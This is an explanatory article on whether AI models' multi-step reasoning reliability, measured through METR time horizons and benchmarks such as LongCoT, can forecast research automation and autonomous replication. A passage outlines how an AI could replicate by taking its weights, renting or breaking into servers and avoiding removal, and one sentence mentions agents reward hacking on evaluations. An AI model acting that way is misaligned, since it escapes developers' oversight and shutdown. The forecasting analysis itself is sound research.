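# Reliable multi-step reasoning as a leading indicator in forecasts of AI timelines and risk

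## Reasoning depth, task length and the capabilities being forecast

Forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach capabilities that matter for safety, such as carrying out AI research or keeping themselves running without human help. They look for early signs of these capabilities, and one candidate is the number of dependent reasoning steps that a large language model can complete without a fatal error. This number matters most for agents, which are models that use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take many actions in a row.

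Models now finish some software projects that would take a person weeks. The research organisation Epoch AI developed the benchmark *MirrorCode*, a fixed set of test tasks, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without access to its source code and match the original's output exactly. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code in 14 hours for $251, and the best copies passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The original code is public, so models were probably trained on it. But models also rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they did show signs of having memorised.

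Models do less well at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single capability score. Forecasters therefore have to decide how much the number of steps a model can chain together in a long software project, such as rebuilding a toolkit, shows about when models will run research, or sustain themselves, unaided.

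### Depth and what it is not

Reasoning depth is the number of dependent steps a model must get right in sequence to reach a correct result. Step reliability is the probability that a model gets one such step right, given that the earlier ones were right.

Suppose that on a hospital rota, Ana works on Tuesday, Ben two days after Ana, Carla the day before Ben, Dev three days after Carla, Elena the day after Dev, and Farid two days before Elena. To find Farid's day, a solver has to place Ben on Thursday, Carla on Wednesday, Dev on Saturday, Elena on Sunday and Farid on Friday. The task has a depth of five. If the solver mistakenly puts Ben on Wednesday and makes no other error, everyone after Ben is also placed one day early and the answer is wrong. Step reliability at the fourth step is the chance of placing Elena correctly when Dev is already in the right place. An error that the solver notices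 and corrects takes extra time but doesn't make the final answer wrong.

The amount of text a model writes does not measure its reasoning depth. A list of the capitals of a hundred countries fills two pages, yet no line depends on the one before. A model can also work through several steps without writing any down. Researchers test this by forbidding the chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate reasoning that models usually write out before they answer. A rough estimate in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* would mark a significant speed-up in progress under that restriction. Counting visible actions does not measure depth either, because any count of steps depends on how the solver divides up the work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually take fewer actions than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write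 code in one go that a person would write and revise in stages.

The difficulty of a single step is also separate from task length. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a few minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people know how to do the second. Rein, a METR researcher, replied that METR wants to factor out the expertise a task needs, and that one intuition for what remains is the number of actions, though he called that intuition "problematic and mushy". METR's own tasks vary in how much expertise they need. One requires finding a hash collision, meaning two inputs that give the same output, in a modified version of an old cryptographic algorithm. The solver has to know the published attacks and adapt one, so Rein described the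 task as depending more on expertise than on long sequences of actions.

Task length causes the most trouble because it is what evaluators measure. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish within an hour. If every answer has to be right, errors still accumulate over the whole set, but a wrong answer to one problem doesn't affect the next, and anyone can recheck each answer separately. METR contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

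Long projects may be more like a pile of separate problems than a single debugging session. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, makes this case in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), observing that several people can't usefully share an hour's work on one failing test, but a team can divide a month's work and usually should. Human work seems to become easier to split as it gets longer. On an extreme version of this view, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the parts. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. That should reflect reasoning depth better than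 one person's hours do, since adding people shortens independent work but not a sequence of steps that each depend on the last.

### Time horizon

Forecasters have no standard way to count the dependent steps in a large software task, so they mostly use a model's time horizon as a proxy. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. It pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of a single very slow attempt. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until May 2026, METR had no valid human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

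METR then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the basic version as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of success on tasks that take a human time t. A more able model has a higher α, and a larger β means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon p equals one half, the left side is zero, and t comes out as 2 to the power α/β. Suppose that α is 3, β is 0.5 and t is in minutes. The 50% horizon is then 64 minutes, but the 80% horizon of the same model is only about 9 minutes. A time horizon therefore means little until one knows the success rate that goes with it.

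METR (2026) describes a model's 50% time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. This is not how long the model can run on its own, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The model also may not have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

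Time horizon tracks reasoning depth only to the extent that longer tasks contain longer chains of steps. Rein expects the number of actions in a task to correlate with the time it takes a human, but thinks the number of actions would be harder to estimate. Human time is also an uneven guide to how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the successes and failures of 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

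### Leading indicators and binding constraints

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome of interest does and helps to predict it. Building permits, for example, rise months before the number of finished houses does. AI forecasters want such an indicator because, as Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains, the full automation of AI research has been very hard to measure directly. They have instead extended trends in proxies, such as computing power or time horizon, which risks extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. The measurement also has to stay feasible as the outcome approaches. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

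Whether depth can serve as such an indicator depends partly on the binding constraint on models, which is the factor that now limits their performance. Improving any other factor alone gains little. If the hospital rota example lacked its first clue, that Ana works on Tuesday, a model with perfect step reliability could prove only that Farid works three days after Ana. It could not name Farid's day, even if it could handle a chain of five hundred colleagues.

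Partial knowledge works the same way. Suppose that a model can find Ana's day in the hospital's records in one attempt out of ten and, once it has the day, completes the chain correctly nine times out of ten. Ignoring lucky guesses, it answers correctly 9% of the time. Perfect reasoning would raise that to 10%, and perfect searching would raise it to 90%. The missing fact is therefore the main limit on the model's accuracy until someone supplies it, after which the remaining errors come from the chain of reasoning.

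### The capabilities in question

Research automation means AI systems doing most or all of the work of AI research and development (R&D). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides that work between the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor training runs, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Epoch AI divides the same work into six categories and over sixty tasks.

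Much of the engineering consists of verifiable tasks, whose success a person or program can check automatically or with little effort. The scientists' choices depend more on judgment, which researchers often call research taste: the ability to choose well when no quick, clear test shows which choice is right. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) that covers both kinds of work. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones.

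Safety forecasts single out research automation because it could speed up everything else. Toner and colleagues worry mainly that people would understand and oversee less of the research and have less time to react to new capabilities. If each improvement helped produce the next, progress could accelerate inside a company with few outward signs until the resulting systems went into use. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation.

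Uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work, can grow long before AI does most of the work. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a METR investigation of Anthropic that the company had probably crossed this threshold by November.

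Autonomous replication means an AI system obtaining computing power, copying itself onto the new machines and keeping itself running without human help. The system would need access to its own weights, the large files of numbers that make up a model. It would have to rent servers or break into them, move the weights, install the software that runs them, and then keep paying bills, repairing faults and avoiding removal. Developers can normally respond to a dangerous model by switching it off, but they can't do this to copies on machines they do not control.

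In a long cyber operation, the attacker maps a network, gets into one machine, acquires wider permissions, moves on to other machines and reaches the target data or equipment, all without alerting the defenders. Most stages use something gained in the previous one, such as a stolen password. An AI system that could do all this alone would let people without the skill or staff carry out serious attacks, and the same abilities would help a system trying to replicate. Rein says one reason METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, cybersecurity and AI R&D is that the threats that most concern METR, including attacks of this kind, depend heavily on those skills.

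### Four views of what binds first

All these capabilities involve long chains of dependent steps, but they also require knowledge, judgment and interaction with the world, and researchers disagree about which of these requirements will limit models first. One view is that models already have most of the skill and knowledge needed for single steps, but fail because they cannot string enough steps together. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put forward a version of this view in March 2025. A second view is that models lack facts, expertise or familiarity with the particular project, which correct inference cannot replace. A third is that models lack judgment, so that a model can carry out every step of a plan correctly and still achieve little because it chose the wrong problem or cannot tell a promising result from a useless one. A fourth is that the limit lies outside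 the model, because experiments take time to run, equipment and money are scarce, and other people may be slow to respond.

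## How errors at each step limit the length of a task

The view that models fail because they cannot string enough steps together starts from simple arithmetic. If a model has the same probability p of getting each step right, called its step reliability, and a single error ruins the result, then it completes a chain of n steps with probability pⁿ. A solver with a step reliability of 0.9 would get all five steps of the hospital rota right only 59% of the time.

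The same formula gives the longest chain that a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate, but only 22 steps with an 80% success rate. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the figures rise to 693 and 223.

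| Step reliability | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the length of the chain at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the chain from 69 steps to 138. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the chain by a factor that does not depend on p. The chain at 80% success is about 3.1 times shorter than the chain at 50%, and the chain at 99% is about 69 times shorter.

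### Two readings of the formula

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning in a debate at New York University in March 2023 to argue that autoregressive language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, are "doomed". He assumed that each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that the answer can't recover afterwards. If that chance is 1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about one chance in 23,000 of being right. Treating every token as a step overstates the problem, because a model could often have chosen a different token without changing the result. But the argument also applies to larger steps, because any fixed error rate, however small, makes a long enough chain almost certain to fail.

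Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions but draw a more hopeful conclusion. Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% increases the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success from under 7 to 69. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600 steps, although scores on a benchmark of short questions would rise by less than one percentage point. A developer who starts at 99% can keep doubling the length of the chain with gains of 0.5 percentage points, then 0.25, then 0.125. Progress on short tasks can therefore seem to be running out while the length of the tasks that models can complete grows exponentially.

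LeCun lengthens the chain at a fixed error rate, while Sinha and colleagues lower the error rate and hold the success rate fixed. Both conclusions follow from the formula. Forecasts depend on how fast the error rate falls from one model to the next, which the formula does not specify. In METR's original data, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, as one would expect if errors per unit of human work had halved just as often.

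### Error recovery

The formula also leaves out correction, which is how people finish long projects despite frequent mistakes. Suppose a model makes an error at 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of its errors before anything depends on them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. Catching 95% of errors instead of 90% would double that length again, just as halving the error rate would, but a test of single steps would not detect the improvement in correction.

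This calculation assumes that the repairs are correct, that the model leaves sound work alone, and that all errors are equally easy to catch. But a model that has misread its instructions may check its work against the same misreading each time, in which case repeating the check doesn't help.

Evidence on how well models recover from errors is mixed. METR's original paper on time horizons, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that in a sample of agents' runs, newer models adapted to mistakes much better than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Mistakes are easier to detect in software tasks because agents can see failing tests and error messages. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total without such signals, and found that asking them to recheck it at every turn helped little. Google's Gemma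 3 models improved at first, but then the long checks filled their context windows. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which reason before answering, hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Voting among several attempts and splitting a task into separately checked parts can also lower the effective error rate.

### Constant failure rates and half-lives

METR's data record how long tasks take people, not how many steps they contain. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, bridged the gap by assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. This is what a constant step reliability produces if every minute of human work contains about the same number of steps. An agent's success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope,

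S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the task's length in human time and T is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task.

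Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. With horizons doubling every seven months, the half-life model also implies that the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

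Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. They were about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks. Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the human results pool people of different ability. Even if each person failed at a constant rate, the weaker ones would tend to fail early and the stronger ones would keep the average up on long tasks. In a footnote, Ord added that the AI results might pool easy and hard tasks in the same way.

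Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard generalisation of exponential decay:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

λ sets the overall time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimate of k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. If so, they would do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

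### Experiments that check each step

Every task in METR's suite has a single length, and METR bases its curves only on whether the agent finished the task. To see how the error rate changes during a task, researchers have built artificial tasks in which they can check every step.

Sinha and colleagues designed their task so that a model needs neither knowledge nor a plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was less than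 50% likely to still be right. With a constant reliability of 99% per step, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, although the task needed no more knowledge than the smaller ones already had.

Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost always right at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy at that turn fell. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Increasing the size of the model did not eliminate the effect. Qwen3 models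 that reasoned before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Self-conditioning hurts recovery, because a model that becomes less accurate after an error is less likely to notice it and get back on track. The share of errors it repairs may therefore be lowest in the runs that most need repair. Self-conditioning does not lower step reliability, which by definition covers only steps taken when all the earlier ones were right. It also does not change the outcome of a task with no second chances, since the first error already means failure. Sinha and colleagues also read published records of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they warn that judging individual steps in such runs is subjective.

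The same study measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to about one error in 540 steps for Gemini, one in 1,900 for Claude and one in 10,000 for GPT-5. All three would score above 99.8% on a test of single additions. The 18-fold difference in length between GPT-5 and Gemini is the clearest support for the hopeful reading of the formula, although it comes from 2025 models on a task far simpler than software engineering.

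*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports more pessimistic results from 10,664 runs across nine models. Three of its four tasks involved following a series of instructions, such as updating account balances or editing a short string. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to find the next. On long tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error.

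The drop from 0.58 to 0.44 may not be a sign that the risk of error rises during a run, although Mittal takes it as one. If agents rarely recover from errors, more of them are off track in the last third than in the first, so average accuracy would fall even if the risk of a first error never changed. The hidden-chain results are better evidence that the risk rises. If step reliability were constant, doubling the length of the chain should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time over 8 steps, so it should have succeeded about 76% of the time over 16, but its success rate was 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, when it should have fallen only to 45%. However, the rounding suggests that each rate is based on only about 15 attempts, and most of the models were small or old by 2026. Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks deserve less weight. Mittal applies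 the pⁿ formula to an average step reliability of 0.61 and gets 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%.

Shortening the history had opposite effects in these two studies. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing the model only its most recent turns. Keeping a running total requires only the latest sum, so older turns contain little except past mistakes. In Mittal's experiments, success fell more steeply with task length when agents carried forward a shortened record. Mittal attributes this to the loss of some of the agent's own earlier reasoning, which it still needs.

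Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested more directly whether step reliability is a fixed property of a model. The model starts with a digit and, at each step, multiplies the current value by a number from one list and adds a number from another. Zhao gave 100 such problems to the open model Qwen3-8B, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of the longer one. The gap was more than 30 percentage points in a repeat with gpt-oss-20b, another open model.

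Most of this effect in Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of it. A version in which no step used the previous result still showed a drop, though a smaller one, so the effect does not require dependent steps. Errors also accumulated faster in the second half of the 48-step task than in the first. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. The later steps were therefore no harder in themselves, but the model was less reliable at them when they came at the end of a long problem. A single figure for per-step reliability cannot describe the model on both short and long tasks.

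### A check on METR's time horizons

The step-by-step experiments suggest that error rates rise with length, while the Weibull fits to METR's data suggest that they fall. The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons helps explain the conflict. Under a single constant error rate, this ratio is ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1, whatever that rate is and however many steps fill a minute of human work, so checking it doesn't require counting steps.

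The reported ratios of 50% to 80% horizons are higher than a constant error rate would give. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and one of its researchers later gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what seems to be the same model, a ratio of about 7. Zhao refitted METR's curves for ten strong models, and the slopes imply ratios from about 4 for Gemini 3 Pro to nearly 10 for Claude Opus 4.6. A Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives a ratio of 6.6, which is within this range. A single constant error rate therefore does not describe METR's results, because models fail too often on short tasks and succeed too often on long ones.

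A falling error rate within each task would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard for a model, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 200 minutes. The model's 80% horizon is then about 7 minutes and its 50% horizon about 32, a ratio of nearly 5, even though its error rate is constant within each task. Failures on hard tasks lower the success rate even at short lengths. Beyond an hour, nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, where the success rate falls slowly as length increases.

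Zhao proves that whenever METR's fitted curve has a ratio of 4 or more, some mixture of tasks, each with its own constant error rate, reproduces the curve exactly. Mixtures of tasks with rising error rates can also reproduce it. The Weibull fits therefore do not show that agents become less likely to err as a task goes on, and the possibility in Ord's 2025 footnote remains open.

Repeated attempts at the same task show that such a mixture is present, and that success near a model's 50% horizon depends more on which task the model gets than on whether it makes a chance error. METR normally runs each task six times. If a model had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at tasks near its horizon, all six attempts would agree only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's attempts all agreed on about two thirds of such tasks. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs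 across METR's data were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

This counts against the idea that the agent could do any of the tasks but makes random errors. Reasoning depth could still be the limit. Of two tasks that each take a person two hours, one may require 50 dependent steps and the other 5,000. A model with a step reliability of 0.999 would nearly always finish the first and almost never the second. A model could also fail a task every time because it lacks a fact or skill the task requires, in which case better step reliability would not help. Success rates alone do not distinguish these explanations.

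Zhao also used the agreement between repeated runs to estimate how error rates change within METR's tasks. The estimates suggested rising rates for nine of the ten strong models, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The result also depends on the assumption that the opening of a long task is as easy as a short task of the same length, which was not true in Zhao's experiments.

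The ratio is a weak measurement because METR reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off the same logistic curve. The curve's slope alone determines the ratio, and results at any task length can change the slope. According to METR, a model that improves on tasks it rarely solves can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter. The ratio also depends on the choice of tasks. In Zhao's refits, GPT-5 has a ratio of about 3.5 on METR's original suite and 5.7 on the larger one that replaced it.

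Other statistical methods change the 80% horizon much more. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. For the model whose 80% horizon METR put at 42 minutes, Moss estimated about 110 minutes on a task of average difficulty for its length and about 5 minutes on a task picked at random. A statistician who works with METR used a similar approach, handled tasks without measured human times separately, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models.

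The disagreement is even wider at the success rates that much practical work requires. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, yet the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Its whole suite contained only 228 tasks.

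## What would make reasoning depth a leading indicator

Building permits are a good leading indicator of construction, but they would mislead forecasters if officials changed which buildings need a permit, and they would add little if mortgage applications predicted construction just as well. A measure of reasoning depth faces similar risks as an early sign of research automation or autonomous replication, so it has to pass four tests.

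A measure of reasoning depth should rise when a model's reasoning depth improves and change little when the model only gains knowledge or better vision. It should change early enough before the outcome for people to act. Models that reason more deeply tend to be better at nearly everything, so the measure should also improve forecasts that already use general capability. A given score should keep its meaning for new kinds of model, including models whose developers trained them on tasks similar to those in the test.

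A measure that does not isolate reasoning depth could still be a good leading indicator. Time horizon might predict research automation well because it reflects a mixture of knowledge, care and depth. Forecasters could then rely on it, but its success would not show that depth was the reason it worked.

### Two measures

Motwani, Nichols and colleagues tried to isolate long reasoning from other abilities in *LongCoT* (2026). Their benchmark has 2,500 expert-designed problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, each with a short prompt and a verifiable answer. A model has to work through a graph of interdependent steps to solve each problem, which takes tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Leading models can manage each step on its own, so Motwani and colleagues attribute failures to the length of the reasoning.

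When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. There appear to be no public results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Those low scores could rise quickly. Suppose every problem had 100 steps and a model could not recover from an error. GPT-5.2's score would then correspond to an error rate of about 2.3% per step. A model with an error rate of 1% would solve 37% of the problems, and one with an error rate of 0.1% would solve 90%. To reach 90% from GPT-5.2's score, developers would have to halve the error rate about four and a half times. At one halving every 3.6 months, METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, that would take about 16 months. After that, LongCoT would need longer problems to distinguish the best models.

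METR's time horizon is a less direct measure, but it covers models going back to 2019. The tasks come from RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research engineering, HCAST, a broader collection of software tasks, and a set of shorter exercises. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program scores the result. METR first connects a model to tools and tries it on a small practice set to fix problems unrelated to the model's ability. It then collects about 1,000 runs on the main tasks. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent gets credit without doing the task, and correct the scores before METR fits its curve.

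By early 2026, models were outgrowing these tasks. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the original ones had taken contractors eight hours or less. In January it had released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added long tasks and dropped some flawed ones. The earlier estimate of progress, a doubling every seven months, meant about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post about the revision, put the new pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months.

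The revised suite was soon too short as well. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra noted that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few very long tasks and the model succeeded at most of them. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

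Errors in human times affect a trend less than they affect a single horizon. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting for noise in the times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

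An error that grows with task length would be more damaging. Suppose experts estimate one-hour tasks correctly but believe that 20-hour tasks take 40 hours. A model series that seemed to go from a one-hour to a 40-hour horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached only 20 hours, and the true doubling time would be 4.4 months. The opposite error is also possible. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

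### Whether the measures isolate depth

LongCoT isolates depth better than realistic work tasks do. A model that did not know the necessary chemistry should fail at single steps too, and leading models do not. But the problems also require a lot of text, and length itself causes errors. In Zhao's experiments, models became less reliable on longer problems even when no step used the previous result. A version of LongCoT with the same steps but no links between them would show how many of the failures come from length alone.

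Planning also makes the results harder to interpret. In the hospital rota, each clue leads to the next, but in a graph the solver has to choose which branch to work on and keep track of the ones it has set aside. Motwani and colleagues regard this planning as part of the ability they want to measure, but a model can choose a bad route and then follow it without error.

Time horizon is less specific. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead let difficulty follow any smooth curve that never falls as human time increases. They used the same curve for all 26 models, and the fuller of their two versions also estimated a separate difficulty for each task. To avoid fitting noise, they divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions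 scored better than the straight-line model on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

The fitted curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which counts against time horizon as a measure of depth. If difficulty depended on the number of dependent steps, and longer tasks had more of them, half-hour tasks would be clearly harder than three-minute ones. Either the extra minutes add few dependent steps, or something else matters more over this range, such as the obscure knowledge that some short tasks require.

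This mostly affects the record of older models. Much of the improvement in accuracy came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the different methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models. But the longest tasks in the suite took about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond that length. If difficulty levels off again among tasks that take weeks, horizons could double several times with little improvement in the models.

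Outside software, horizons often reflect abilities that have little to do with depth. METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that require a model to look at the screen, partly because of poor perception. Having to use a screen does not reduce a model's reasoning depth by that much. METR also put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

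In some domains, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether models succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success rates, although price should roughly track hours of work. The METR researcher who reported this could not explain it.

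The shape of METR's curve is not evidence that depth causes the failures either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's curve and an exponential decay, which a constant error rate would produce, to models' results on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The two fits ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. The paper therefore treats horizons as summaries of success on a particular benchmark, not as evidence of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

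### Lead time

No study has measured how far reasoning depth leads research automation or any other outcome in safety forecasts. LongCoT has only its launch scores, so there is no trend to compare with anything. Time horizon has a long trend, but it is too smooth to show any lead.

Suppose that time horizon doubles every T months and that some measure of automation follows the same path exactly L months later. The later curve is

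2^((t − L)/T) = 2^(−L/T) × 2^(t/T)

The right-hand side is the original curve multiplied by a constant. With a doubling time of four months, an outcome that lags by four months looks the same as one that moves at the same time but is half as large. No natural scale connects hours of task length with the share of research that AI systems do, so forecasters cannot tell the two cases apart from the data. Another decade of the same data, if growth stayed steady, would not let them determine the lead time.

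A change in the indicator's pace would help, because one could see whether it came before a change in the outcome's. Building permits are useful largely because they fall before construction does. Time horizon growth may have changed pace once. METR's original report suggested that horizons might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this.

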